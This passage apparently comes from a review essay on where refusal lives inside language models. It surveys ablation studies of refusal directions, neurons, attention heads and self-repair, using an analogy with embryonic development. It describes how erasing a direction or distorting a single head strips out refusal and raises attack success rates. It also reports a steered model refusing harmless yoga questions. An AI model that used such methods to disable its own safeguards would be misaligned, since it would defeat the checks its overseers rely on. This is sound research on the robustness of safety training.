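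The same study shows why finding information about harm in a component does not prove that the component produces refusal. Activations in over half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of ability, pruning the heads that did this best weakened refusal less than pruning the selected weights did. Similarly, Conklin's yellow pigment marked the cells that would become muscle but did not cause them to become muscle.

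Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked the usual refusal phrases. Their figures therefore don't distinguish harmful answers from safe replies without those phrases.

### One direction that every layer can write to

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared the average residual stream on harmful instructions with the average on harmless ones, and took the difference as the refusal direction. They then erased this direction at every layer and every token. If *x* is the residual stream and *r* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the result is

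*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

The product *r* · *x* measures how far the stream points along the direction, and the subtraction reduces this product to zero. On 100 harmful instructions, models that had refused nearly everything refused far less after the change and gave unsafe answers. Arditi and colleagues scored refusal phrases and harmful content separately, so the change went beyond wording. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

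General ability hardly changed. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because some of its topics, such as conspiracy theories, are close to those that models refuse to discuss.

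In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a single direction is only one dimension, but any attention head or MLP in any layer can add to it, so it isn't confined to one place in the network. Suppose that each of 32 layers adds 0.5 along the refusal direction, for a total of 16. Ablating one layer removes 0.5, or about 3% of the signal, while erasing the direction removes all 16 because it acts on every layer at once. The direction's nearest counterpart in an embryo is the balance between Hörstadius's two gradients, a single quantity that extends from one pole of the egg to the other.

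The edited models sometimes replied safely without the direction. Llama 2's default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, contains explicit safety guidelines. With this prompt, the edited models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 22.6%, 6.9% and 4.4% of test prompts, compared with 61% to 80% without it. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models gave harmful answers to 75% to 84% either way. Llama 2 can evidently still use written guidelines after the direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

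### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for individual neurons behind refusal in Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller Qwen model with 350,208 of them. Their measure of refusal is a gap between the model's scores for possible first tokens: the average for refusing openings minus the average for compliant ones. They rated each neuron's importance as

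*I* = *c* × Δ*a*

Here *c* is how strongly the neuron's output favours openings that refuse over openings that comply, and Δ*a* is the change in its activation when the harmful words in a prompt become harder to recognise. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to harmful content and affects the opening words of the reply.

The 50 highest-scoring neurons, 0.014% of the total, all lie in the last fifth of the network. Ablating them cut the gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. When the researchers copied the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless prompts, the model refused all six. A whole network had first computed those activations, as in the transplants by Chen and colleagues. The search was repeatable, since running it on two random halves of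 the prompts found 47 of the same 50 neurons.

On 520 harmful prompts, ablation changed the format of 80% of the replies, but only 3 replies complied, and all 3 included disclaimers. In 296 cases, ablation replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, often followed by a discussion of the legal consequences. Another 96 replies became hedged and hard to classify. A judge that searched only for stock refusals would have reported a large loss of safety.

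A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict this. Of 14 prompts that the intact model refused, 12 switched to "compliance" after the same ablation, in replies of at most 60 tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the larger test's 3 in 520 unless the smaller test counted warnings and hedged openings as compliance. The larger test is probably more reliable because it classified replies by content.

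Liu and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety behaviour:

- The stock refusal, which failed when they ablated the 50 neurons.
- A warning about harm, which took over as they ablated between 50 and 200 neurons and still appeared after 500.
- An argument against the harmful premise based on facts, which appeared beyond 200 neurons and which they describe as indestructible in their tests.

They attribute the warnings and the factual arguments to knowledge from pretraining, carried by attention and the residual stream. The ablations support this only in part, because they show that the deeper levels don't depend on the selected neurons but don't show where those levels are. "Indestructible" may also be too strong a word. Ablating 1,000 neurons switched all 14 prompts in the short test, though that test has the scoring problem just described.

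### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The 50-neuron result does not hold in every model. Ablating 50 neurons found in the same way cut the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B, on another set of prompts, and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. It had no effect in Gemma-2-9B, however many neurons the researchers ablated. Liu and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated in a bottleneck of late neurons in Qwen and spread along the residual stream in Llama. They think an extra rescaling step after each block shields Gemma 2. Some earlier neurons in Gemma 2 appear to carry a refusal signal, but attention cancels it before the model produces its first token.

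To predict these differences, they divide the refusal signal that the last layer adds by the signal already in the residual stream. Across 13 models, this ratio accounts for 81% of the variation in how much ablation reduces the gap. It predicts the results for individual models less accurately. The ratio is 0.62 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.20 in Gemma-3-4B, yet ablation reduced the gap by 39% in both.

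The search method may also make refusal in Llama look more spread out than it is. A more conventional method, which ranks neurons by how sensitive the output is to them, found 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B whose ablation cut the gap by 49%, compared with 34% for the neurons Liu and colleagues chose. A weak result from one search therefore does not prove that refusal is distributed. Ablating 1,000 neurons in this model ended refusal on every prompt tested, but about half of the replies were garbled, so the damage was no longer specific to refusal.

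### Losing one kind of refusal and keeping another

Different reasons for refusing may involve different components. When Liu and colleagues searched for neurons using prompts about suicide, only 66% of the top 50 were also in the general set. Ablating the general set made 7 of 17 replies about suicide clearer refusals.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) found a sharper separation in Gemma-2-9B, the model in which ablating neurons had no effect. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal details about the model itself, such as its system prompt. They ablated features rather than neurons. Features are patterns of activation that a separately trained network identifies, and they removed 250 of about 16,000 in one middle layer. Removing features associated with harmful content cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and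 left refusal of questions about the model at 100%. Removing features associated with questions about the model cut refusal of those questions to 35% and left refusal of harmful requests at 95%. Ablating random features had no such effect.

This resembles mosaic development, since losing either kind of refusal leaves the other intact. But each test set had only 10 to 20 prompts, and the loss was clearer for harmful requests than for questions about the model. On questions about the model, a judge found that outright refusals fell from 65% to 40% of replies, but evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%, and the model disclosed little more than before. Average compliance on these questions rose by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, which could be chance, compared with 0.85 for harmful requests.

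Khindkar and Povarova also found that an intervention can change how a model refuses without stopping it from refusing. They added the direction for harmful content while the model was refusing questions about itself. It mostly kept refusing, but words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. When they instead ablated harmful-content features in a late layer, some replies changed from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. Liu and colleagues saw much the same change in Qwen using a different kind of component, so it is less likely to be an artefact of one method.

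### The training method changes the circuit

A circuit is a set of components that work together to produce a behaviour. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether the way a model learns to refuse affects its refusal circuit. They trained each of three pretrained models in three ways. In plain imitation, the model learned from example replies. In imitation with reasoning, the examples first explained why a request was safe or harmful. In preference training, the model learned from pairs of a better and a worse reply. They then exchanged activations between runs on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to measure how much each component contributed to refusal.

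| Model | Plain imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest effect in one late attention head, which suppresses refusal | Largest effect in one late MLP | Spread across MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly | Uneven, with two late MLPs that have opposite effects | Spread evenly |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs | Late MLPs, one of which strongly suppresses refusal | Late MLPs |

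Depending on how it is trained, the same pretrained Llama can therefore end up with the largest effect on refusal in an attention head, in an MLP, or in no single place. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effect regardless of training. This is a reason not to treat locality as a fixed property of refusal, or even of a model family.

The versions differed in more than their training method, however. Preference training used 11,179 examples, against 20,000 for the other two methods. The trained models also refused to different degrees. On one set of harmful prompts, Gemma's attack success rate was 31.0% after plain imitation, 7.9% after imitation with reasoning and 0% after preference training. Some of the differences between circuits might come from how strongly each model refuses. The rankings of Gemma's components were also unstable across resampled sets of prompts, except after imitation with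 reasoning. One would expect this instability if many components have nearly equal effects.

A large effect in one component did not give control over the behaviour either. Llama's prominent head worked against refusal, and steering it produced repetitive text. Steering single heads in Gemma did not reliably help.

### One attention head in Llama 2

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the most striking claim of locality. Altering one of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, or 0.006% of its parameters, raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna, another chat model built on the same pretrained Llama 2, the rate rose from 27% to 55%. These figures come from choosing the head separately for each prompt, but choosing one head for a whole set of prompts worked about as well in Llama 2. Altering three heads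 brought the rate to 72%, and scores on general tests fell only a little.

It is odd that one head could do this in Llama 2 when 50 neurons barely affected harmful compliance in Qwen3-4B. One obvious difference is that Llama 2 is an older model, and the results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its training could have left it with an unusually important head. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) ablated attention in a small Qwen model and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model and found no compact refusal circuit in either.

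The components also do different jobs. The most important head in Llama 2 is in one of the first few layers, while the Qwen neurons are near the end. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a pathway in which some attention heads detect harmful content, neurons pass the signal on, and later heads produce the refusal. Ablating the detecting heads or the neurons sharply reduced the later heads' contribution, even though the later heads were intact. If Llama 2 and Qwen both work roughly like this, damage to an early head could stop a model from detecting harmful content, while damage to late neurons would change only how it expresses a decision already made. This is plausible, but the ablation experiment measured a signal inside the network, not whether the replies were harmful.

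The studies also scored replies differently. Liu and colleagues classified them by content, while Zhou and colleagues searched for keywords. The keyword list was broad enough to include "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful", so it would have counted many of Qwen's warnings as refusals. The rise in Llama 2 therefore can't simply consist of warnings that replaced stock refusals. But a reply without any of those words may still contain no usable harmful content. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) avoided this problem by using a judge model to score harmful content after head ablation in two Llama and two Qwen models. Nguyen and colleagues cite it for the finding that 50 heads mediate safety in Llama models. This supports a role for attention heads, but a less extreme one than the single-head result suggests.

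The kind of ablation may matter most. Zhou and colleagues got their large effects by making a head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that it still produced an output, but an indiscriminate one. When they instead reduced a head's output almost to nothing, attack success rose by only 3 to 7 percentage points on two sets of prompts with one head chosen for each prompt, and by no more than 1 point with one head for the whole set. Doing this to larger groups of heads chosen for each prompt raised attack success by up to 45 points.

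The two kinds of ablation mostly picked out different heads, so their results do not compare distorting and silencing the same head. Silencing may also understate a head's role because of self-repair. Still, if refusal depended on the output of one head, silencing that head should have done more. Like Roux's dead frog cell, a head that attends to everything equally is still present and can disturb the rest of the system, because it sends an abnormal signal to nearly every later layer. The good scores on general tests are evidence against widespread disruption, but not against disruption that mainly affects refusal. The result shows that one malfunctioning head can break refusal in Llama 2, but not that refusal sits in that head.

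### Which results resemble a localised determinant

None of the experiments on Llama 2's heads or weights tested whether those components could produce refusal by themselves. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this. They worked partly with Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B straight from pretraining, when both models already refuse some harmful requests. In each model, they searched for a small set of MLP units that would cause refusal when active alone and compliance when removed. The sets they found contained under 1% of the MLP units. With all other MLP units off, the models refused all 50 harmful prompts in one test. With the set ablated, they almost never refused, and attack success on 159 prompts rose from 48% to 91% in Llama and from 33% to 89% in Qwen.

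These sets of components look necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they have no definite location. Independent searches of the same model produced sets that shared only 26% of their combined members. Several different sets can evidently produce refusal, which is closer to the regulative development of Driesch's sea urchins than to the mosaic development of ascidians.

The evidence for the other two conditions is also weaker than it appears. General damage could explain much of the effect in Qwen, where ablating a random set of the same size raised attack success to 64%, but not in Llama, where doing so made almost no difference. The isolated sets ran with every attention head still on, so they weren't producing refusals on their own. The search rewarded refusal, so it may have built a refusing network from ordinary components rather than found an existing one. A network that refused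 every request, including harmless ones, would also score 100%.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether MLP weights are enough to produce refusal by copying them from safety-trained models into versions without that training. Copying layers 8 to 11 had the strongest effect of any single block, but adding more trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal. Hörstadius similarly found that extra micromeres upset the balance of a sea urchin fragment. A component's effect can depend on what else is present, so even a successful transplant doesn't show that the component works alone.

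These middle layers are also far from the late-layer neurons that Liu and colleagues identified. The two findings can both hold if training changes one part of the network and the effect appears in another. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in Qwen2.5-7B, where the largest changes from post-training were all in attention weights and none involved the 50 neurons their method selected.

| Result | Necessary for refusal? | Sufficient? | Definite location? |
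|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: under 3% of weights | Yes, judged by refusal phrases | Not tested | No, scattered by design |
| Arditi and colleagues: one direction | Largely, but less so in Llama 2 with its system prompt | Yes | No, any layer can write to it |
| Liu and colleagues: 50 neurons | Only for the stock refusal | Yes, on six harmless prompts | Yes, in Qwen3-4B |
| Zhou and colleagues: one attention head | When distorted, but hardly when silenced | Not tested | Yes, in Llama 2 |
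| Yu and colleagues: under 1% of MLP units | Yes, though partly through general damage in Qwen | Yes, with all attention heads on | No, 26% overlap |

The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B are the best match for a localised determinant like Macho-1, but they determine only the stock refusal. Without them, the model still withholds harmful help but explains itself differently. For withholding help, none of these studies found a set of components that meets all three conditions.

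## Whether other components compensate at once

Silencing a single attention head in Llama 2 barely weakened refusal. Either the head did little, or later components made up for its loss. Researchers can tell these apart by comparing two measurements. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every possible token a score. A component's direct effect is how much its own output adds to a token's score while all other components stay fixed. Its total effect is how much the score drops when a researcher removes the component and lets the later ones respond. The compensation is the difference:

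compensation = direct effect − total effect

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6. The rest of the network has restored 1.4, or 70% of the loss. If removing the head lowered the score by 2.5, the compensation would be −0.5, because later components relied on the head and did worse without it. With spare capacity alone, no other component would change, so removing the head would lower the score by 2.0.

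### One attention layer takes over from another

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named player plays. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with the one it gave on a different prompt. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added much more to the score of the model's preferred token, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

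Researchers who had earlier seen backup heads in the small model GPT-2 suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which trains the other parts to work without them. But DeepMind had trained its own model without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training might sometimes break components by accident, with a similar effect, but they present this as conjecture.

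Another attention layer provided only part of the compensation. Some late MLPs normally lower the score of the model's preferred token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

### Partial and noisy repair

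In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) used smaller ablations and more varied text. They ablated single heads in several GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, using ordinary text of the kind found in training data. For each head, they concentrated on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Ablating many of the heads in the later layers led to some repair, but on average it was incomplete. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that the model predicted better without the head.

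They identified two mechanisms. One is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the model computes its scores. A head with a large direct effect usually pushes the stream in the same direction as other components, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The divisor shrinks too, which scales up everything that remains. For a head whose output affects only this final step, the change in the correct token's score is

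Δ*L* = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) *L* + (*S*/*S*′) Δ*d*

where *L* is the original score, Δ*d* is the change in the head's direct effect, and *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after ablation. Suppose *L* is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost head costs 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. More than half of the loss has been made good even though no other component has changed its output.

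Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. They also warn against treating the number as precise. The kind of ablation matters too. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on every token when they set the output to zero.

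The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Some neurons partly cancel what an earlier component has written, and they cancel less when that component is removed. The 70% repair in the opening example could arise this way. If the head adds 2.0 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, together they contribute 0.6. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.6, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

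A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons in its last layer, the neuron that compensated most offset 10% of one head's direct effect on its own in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### Unfinished work

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines a draft of the answer in the residual stream. Several heads can do the same job, and the earliest usually does it and leaves a signal that it is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. This would be the closest match for regulation in an embryo, where the remaining cells also respond to what is missing.

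Some of their evidence fits the hypothesis. When they fed one GPT-2 head's output back into its own input, the head contributed less, as expected if its output signals that the task is already done. Heads known only as backups in one task also perform the same function spontaneously in other text. But they report that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the previous occurrence, did not seem to be repaired. Other tasks rely on several heads working in a fixed order, which is hard to reconcile with each layer simply improving a draft.

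In a related test, Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only models on intact number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers in the prompts. The models often still continued the sequences correctly. The recovery built up across layers, and ablating all eight heads in any one layer made little difference on average. Iterative inference predicts this kind of gradual improvement, but the network itself was intact, so the experiment doesn't show that components can replace one another.

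### Is repair a by-product?

Rushing and Nanda caution that some self-repair may be an artefact of the experiment, because LayerNorm was not designed to repair ablations and ablation can put a network into states that no real text would produce. Later studies suggest that normalisation accounts for a fairly small part of self-repair, at least in the tasks they used.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They scored the model by the margin between the right name and the wrong one. Three attention heads normally supply the right name, but ablating all three lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their normal outputs,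 the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in these heads accounted for part of the compensation.

They then repeated the search for backups with normalisation frozen, and the backups kept about 80% of their gain in importance. The response was also specific to the missing heads, since removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not bring out the same backups. These results are good evidence that the compensation is not just a side effect of rescaling.

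Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much different components contributed to the repair on the same kind of sentence in the larger GPT-2 XL, in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. After they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the right name, the network restored 0.97 points of the margin. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this, and heads that normally suppress the right name supplied 0.32 by suppressing it less. That leaves about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for normalisation.

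In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise the deeper objection that what looks like repair is usually a counterweight, a component that already opposed the ablated one and stops when the opposition is no longer needed. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict signal. They reduced this signal gradually instead of deleting it. At a dose λ of 1 the neurons behave normally, at 0 they don't distinguish true from false, and at −1 they take the values they would have for the opposite statement.

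A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat as the signal weakens and then jump. Most of the later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested followed a straight line instead:

*E*(λ) = *b* + γλ

Here *E* is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, *b* is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so their contribution rose as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

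For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B normally lowered the verdict by about 2.1 points, but raised it by about 1.1 at λ = −1. A straight line between these values gives −0.5 at λ = 0. Deleting the signal would therefore appear to trigger 1.6 points of repair, even though the neuron would still be lowering the verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the neurons they checked. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion does. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Seven of them, all counterweights, followed a straight line.

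Their results count against the idea of a dormant spare that becomes active when needed, and Gong and colleagues' backups were already contributing before the ablation. But the weights don't change during a run, so any compensation has to use existing connections. Release from a restraint can also be part of regulation. A frog cell that makes half an embryo beside a dead neighbour makes a whole one when separated from it. For the comparison, it is more useful to ask whether the remaining components take over the missing work. Gong and colleagues' backups did, since they added more to the right name than before, but the Gemma neuron would not have, since it would only have subtracted less.

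### Less repair in larger Pythia models

Self-repair in a small model may not carry over to a large one. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, and chose ablations that removed similar amounts of direct effect. They also held selected later heads at their normal outputs to see how much their responses mattered. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest models, in points of margin between the right and wrong names.

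| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Margin lost | −0.07 (a slight gain) | 0.58 |
| Margin lost with backup heads held fixed | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Margin lost with backup and suppressing heads held fixed | 0.73 | 1.02 |

The small model recovered slightly more than it had lost, while the large one recovered about a third of its loss. Most of the small model's recovery depended on heads that suppress the correct name. These heads normally subtracted 1.1 points in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model had less suppression to reduce.

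The large model's backup heads did respond, and holding them fixed increased the drop by another 0.30 points. But with both kinds of head held fixed, the drop exceeded the direct effect the researchers had removed. Some other components evidently performed worse without the ablated heads, which would offset part of the backup heads' compensation.

This trend may not hold for other tasks or model families. In a test of induction heads, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes GPT-2's larger models as "the extreme cases of compensation". This result also conflicts with Rushing and Nanda's impression that models don't repair the loss of induction heads. The amount of repair probably depends on the task and the model at least as much as on size, so results from name and induction tasks are a poor guide to whether models would repair refusal.

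### Starting again in the middle of a reply

McKenzie and colleagues saw Llama-3.3-70B restart its answers, a slower recovery that takes many tokens. They call this endogenous steering resistance. They asked models to explain everyday and technical tasks while boosting an unrelated latent, a feature of the kind that Khindkar and Povarova ablated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while boosting a latent for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly correct explanation.

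A judge model split each reply into attempts wherever the tested model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of replies and improved in about half of those, which gives the 3.8% success rate. Four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families stayed below 1%. The judge missed any recovery without an explicit restart, so the total recovery rate could be higher.

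Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart, so the restarts were not just a habit of these models. The researchers then looked for latents involved in the restarts by comparing replies matched to their own prompts with replies matched to the wrong ones, and found 26. Setting these to zero reduced the share of replies with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a relative drop of 25%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random latents with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. On 20 new prompts, zeroing the 26 latents cut the success rate by between 30% and 45%. These latents therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts don't depend on them.

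Another control tested whether the model was detecting the disturbance inside itself or responding to its own off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues had the same model continue the openings of steered replies, but without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes recovery harder.

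Recent on-topic text explains less of what happens after the restart. In 447 cases, the researchers compared how well the model stayed on topic while the steering continued. It scored 8.7 with no helpful opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length as the corrected text, and 54.5 in its own text after a restart. So recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance to the steering or from the wording of the correction, which may keep the model on topic better than an ordinary opening does.

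This kind of recovery resembles embryonic regulation less than a backup head does. No component is missing, and much of the recovery depends on the text the model has already written.

### What this implies for refusal

No published experiment appears to measure a component's direct effect on refusal, its total effect and the compensation between them. The evidence for self-repair comes mainly from tasks in which models recall facts, choose names, judge whether statements are true, or predict ordinary text. McKenzie and colleagues also leave open whether a model would resist steering towards harmful content.

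Some safety studies still use self-repair as an explanation. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) ablated heads that suppress refusal and, citing Rushing and Nanda, gave self-repair as one reason why ablation alone has limited effect. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) considers why removing the refusal direction works less well on some newer models, and suggests that a model with stronger self-repair would keep more of its refusal after the same edit. Both explanations are reasonable, but a behaviour can survive an edit without compensation. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* ablated a middle attention layer in a small Qwen model, and refusal stayed the same. Other components may have compensated, the model may have had spare capacity, or the layer may have had nothing to do with refusal.

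Two results suggest that any compensation is limited. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), ablating 0.1% of MLP activations more than halved refusal in six of eight models. In *From Detection to Refusal*, removing the components that detect harm made the later refusal heads contribute less, whereas compensation would have made them contribute more. The warnings that replaced stock refusals in Qwen3-4B look more like compensation, but they might come from components that were already active and whose effect was hidden until the stock refusals stopped. Nobody has measured whether those components changed.

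The best-known ablation of refusal can't show whether other components compensate at once, because Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction at every layer. If a later head had restored the signal along that direction, the next erasure would have removed it. Their method is good for testing whether refusal depends on the direction, but it blocks the most obvious form of self-repair.

In a fairly simple direct test, a researcher would measure how much one component adds to the refusal gap that Liu and colleagues use, then ablate that component once, at its own layer, and measure how far the gap falls. Holding the later components at their normal outputs, and then freezing normalisation separately, would show where any repair came from. The researcher would also need to check the full replies, since the gap covers only their opening words.

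## Whether safety behaviour is fixed early in training

The ablations described so far all used finished models, so they can show what refusal depends on at the end of training but not when that dependence arose. Roux thought that each cell of a two-cell frog embryo was already set to form one side of the body. A similar claim about a language model, that refusal is fixed early in training, could mean several things. Refusal has an early origin if the components or information it uses appear early in training. It shows early commitment if later training can no longer change it much. Early training has a lasting influence if it still affects the model's behaviour when training ends, even if the model refused nothing during that early period.

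Part of a safety behaviour can originate early in training without the behaviour being fixed early. For example, a model might learn to recognise threats in its first days of training, learn to refuse them in its last, and lose the refusal soon afterwards.

### Blurred and flipped images

The best evidence that an early fault can permanently impair a network comes from image recognition. A critical period, in biology, is a stretch of early life when a temporary loss of sensory input does permanent harm. For example, a kitten that has one eye covered during this period never sees well with that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in a network learning to name objects in small pictures. They first trained it on blurred pictures, made by shrinking each one from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They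 then trained it on sharp pictures for 160 more epochs (passes through the training set), as many as a network trained only on sharp pictures received.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high. Blurring the pictures for only 40 epochs did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was improving fastest, and had little or no effect late in training.

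Other early faults did no lasting damage. Networks trained at first on upside-down pictures, or with swapped labels such as "truck" for every cat, soon caught up once the researchers corrected the fault. Even random noise in place of the pictures did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred pictures learns that pictures have no fine detail, while noise gives it nothing to learn about pictures.

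They also measured how strongly the output depended on the weights in each layer. In a normal network the middle layers mattered most, but in one first trained on blurred pictures the last layer did. Switching to sharp pictures early enough restored the importance of the middle layers, but switching too late hardly changed the balance between layers.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, worked out a possible reason in a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has two pathways, A and B, which receive the same input like a pair of eyes and add their outputs together. For each feature of the task, the last layer of pathway A changes at the rate

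τ d*p*<sub>A</sub>/d*t* = *q*<sub>A</sub><sup>*D*−1</sup> (*S* − *K*<sub>A</sub> − *K*<sub>B</sub>)

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the strength of the last layer, *q*<sub>A</sub> is the strength of the earlier layers, *D* is the number of layers and τ sets the pace. *S* is the total strength that the task requires, and *K*<sub>A</sub> and *K*<sub>B</sub> are what the two pathways currently contribute. Because of the first factor, a pathway with a head start learns faster, and the advantage grows with depth. The bracket is the error that remains. Suppose *S* is 10, and A grows to 10 while the experimenter blocks B. The error is then zero, so nothing pushes B to learn when the block ends.

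In simulations, blocking B for the first 15 of 1,000 epochs led A to learn most of the feature, but blocking it from epoch 100 to 115 made almost no difference. In another simulation, Kleinman and colleagues blocked B for the first 200 epochs and also permanently removed one feature from A. B then learned that feature, while A represented the rest. So even after a critical period, a network can do something like regulation. The effect of early deprivation lasts only where the other pathway has already learned the feature, much as Roux's frog cells failed to regulate only beside a dead neighbour.

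Refusal seems more like the swapped labels than the blur. A model that knows what a bomb is can answer a question about bombs with instructions or an apology, and switching between the two changes the reply more than the understanding. Recognising harm is closer to seeing fine detail, because post-training can only link refusal to harm that the model has already learned to recognise. If this comparison holds, the recognition of harm should form early and persist, while refusal could form late and remain easy to change.

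The comparison with language models is loose. The image networks were trained on the same pictures many times, whereas a language model is trained on much of its pretraining text only once or a few times. The networks with swapped labels also had 160 epochs to recover, which is a far larger share of their training than post-training is of a language model's.

### Introducing safety data at different times

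In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when models received safety data. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, adding the safety data from the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. Models that did not receive it from the start began on text filtered to be safe. The safety data included harmful web text rewritten to explain why it was harmful, and dialogues in which an assistant refused a request. In one version, the researchers also scattered a warning tag through harmful text.

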